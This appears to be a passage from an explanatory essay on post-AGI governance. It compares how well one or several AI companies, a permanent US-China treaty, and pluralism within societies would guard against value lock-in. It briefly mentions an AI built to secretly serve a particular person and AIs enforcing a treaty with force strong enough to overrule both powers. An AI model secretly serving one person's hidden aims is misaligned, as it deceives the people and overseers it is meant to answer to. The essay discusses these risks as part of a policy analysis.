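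Five companies under one government have fewer than five independent sets of values. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model. If each company and the government had a 10 percent chance of holding good values, and the government imposed its own values on all five companies half the time, the chance that good values survived somewhere would be about 25 percent, compared with 41 percent if the government never did so.

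Several companies would still guard against value lock-in better than one. Forethought argues that rivals have the expertise and incentive to expose misconduct, including building an AI that secretly serves a particular person. A president also has limited time and attention, so five companies would probably be less closely tied to the government than one. A merged company could have formal checks on its power, but it could abandon them more easily than it could escape competition.

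The fourth case is a treaty that permanently fixes the number of poles. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse explains why the United States and China might want one. In his example, each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, that gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while a treaty could give each of them 5,000.

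Both sides would prefer an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. They would therefore have to agree before either was confident of victory. Moorhouse thinks even two surviving systems could allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade, which a single autocrat might prevent.

Enforcement would be hard, because the power that pulled ahead could break the treaty and take everything. The two powers could keep their forces balanced as they grew, or install AIs that punished violations even by their own side. They could also build a joint military, controlled by AIs that enforced the treaty and otherwise kept order. A force strong enough to overrule both powers and stop any newcomer might amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Both governments would then remain, but under a single authority, and an error in that authority's instructions could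 also become permanent.

A treaty that permanently limited the world to two poles would also exclude every country that might become a third, much as a condominium over AI would exclude other states from its decisions. It could protect each ruler from conquest while leaving both free to lock in their own values at home. Forethought mainly worries that early deals would lead people to make irreversible decisions before they were wise enough. Moorhouse suggests limiting early deals to a small share of future resources, perhaps 10 percent, or letting a future AI that both sides trust cancel a badly conceived agreement.

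The two powers could also schedule a review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did by providing for one after 30 years. But this would bring back part of the original danger, because each power might race to be stronger when negotiations reopened, and the stronger one could demand a larger share. A treaty that guaranteed a minimum number of powers, without setting a maximum, would leave more room for newcomers, though the others would have to balance the strength of each new power.

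### Pluralism among rulers and within societies

The number of poles measures diversity among rulers, which may differ greatly from diversity among the people they rule. Two dictatorships could be hostile to each other and both forbid debate at home. A single world democracy could contain thousands of religions and political movements, although it would have no competitor to pressure it if it became oppressive.

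Diversity within societies can preserve rare views more reliably than a small number of rulers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one in a million people, weighted by their power, hold the right moral view and act on it. In an open country of 300 million people with evenly shared power, that would be about 300 people. They might achieve a great deal through trade if they could own resources, speak freely and make agreements. If two closed countries each had a single ruler with a 10 percent chance of holding the right view, there would be an 81 percent chance that neither ruler held it.

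AI could reduce people's power within each society. In the past, mistreated groups often won rights by striking, protesting and persuading others. According to *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, human labour would soon become worthless after AGI, while those who could spend the most on computing would have access to the greatest abilities. A strike would then do a government little harm. If the makers of digital minds designed them never to complain, even a democracy full of active citizens could mistreat them without hearing them object.

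New generations may also stop bringing new ideas. The physicist Max Planck thought that science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If parents and governments could choose the beliefs of the next generation, they might stop generational change from producing moral progress, even in a democracy.

The right to leave connects the two kinds of pluralism, because it lets people benefit from having more than one pole. Governments have often wanted to keep or attract workers, which gave them a reason to treat people better. After AGI, a ruler whose machines did all the work would lose little when citizens left, and other countries would have less economic reason to admit them. A second pole might then help people in a locked-in autocracy only if its government was willing to admit them anyway.
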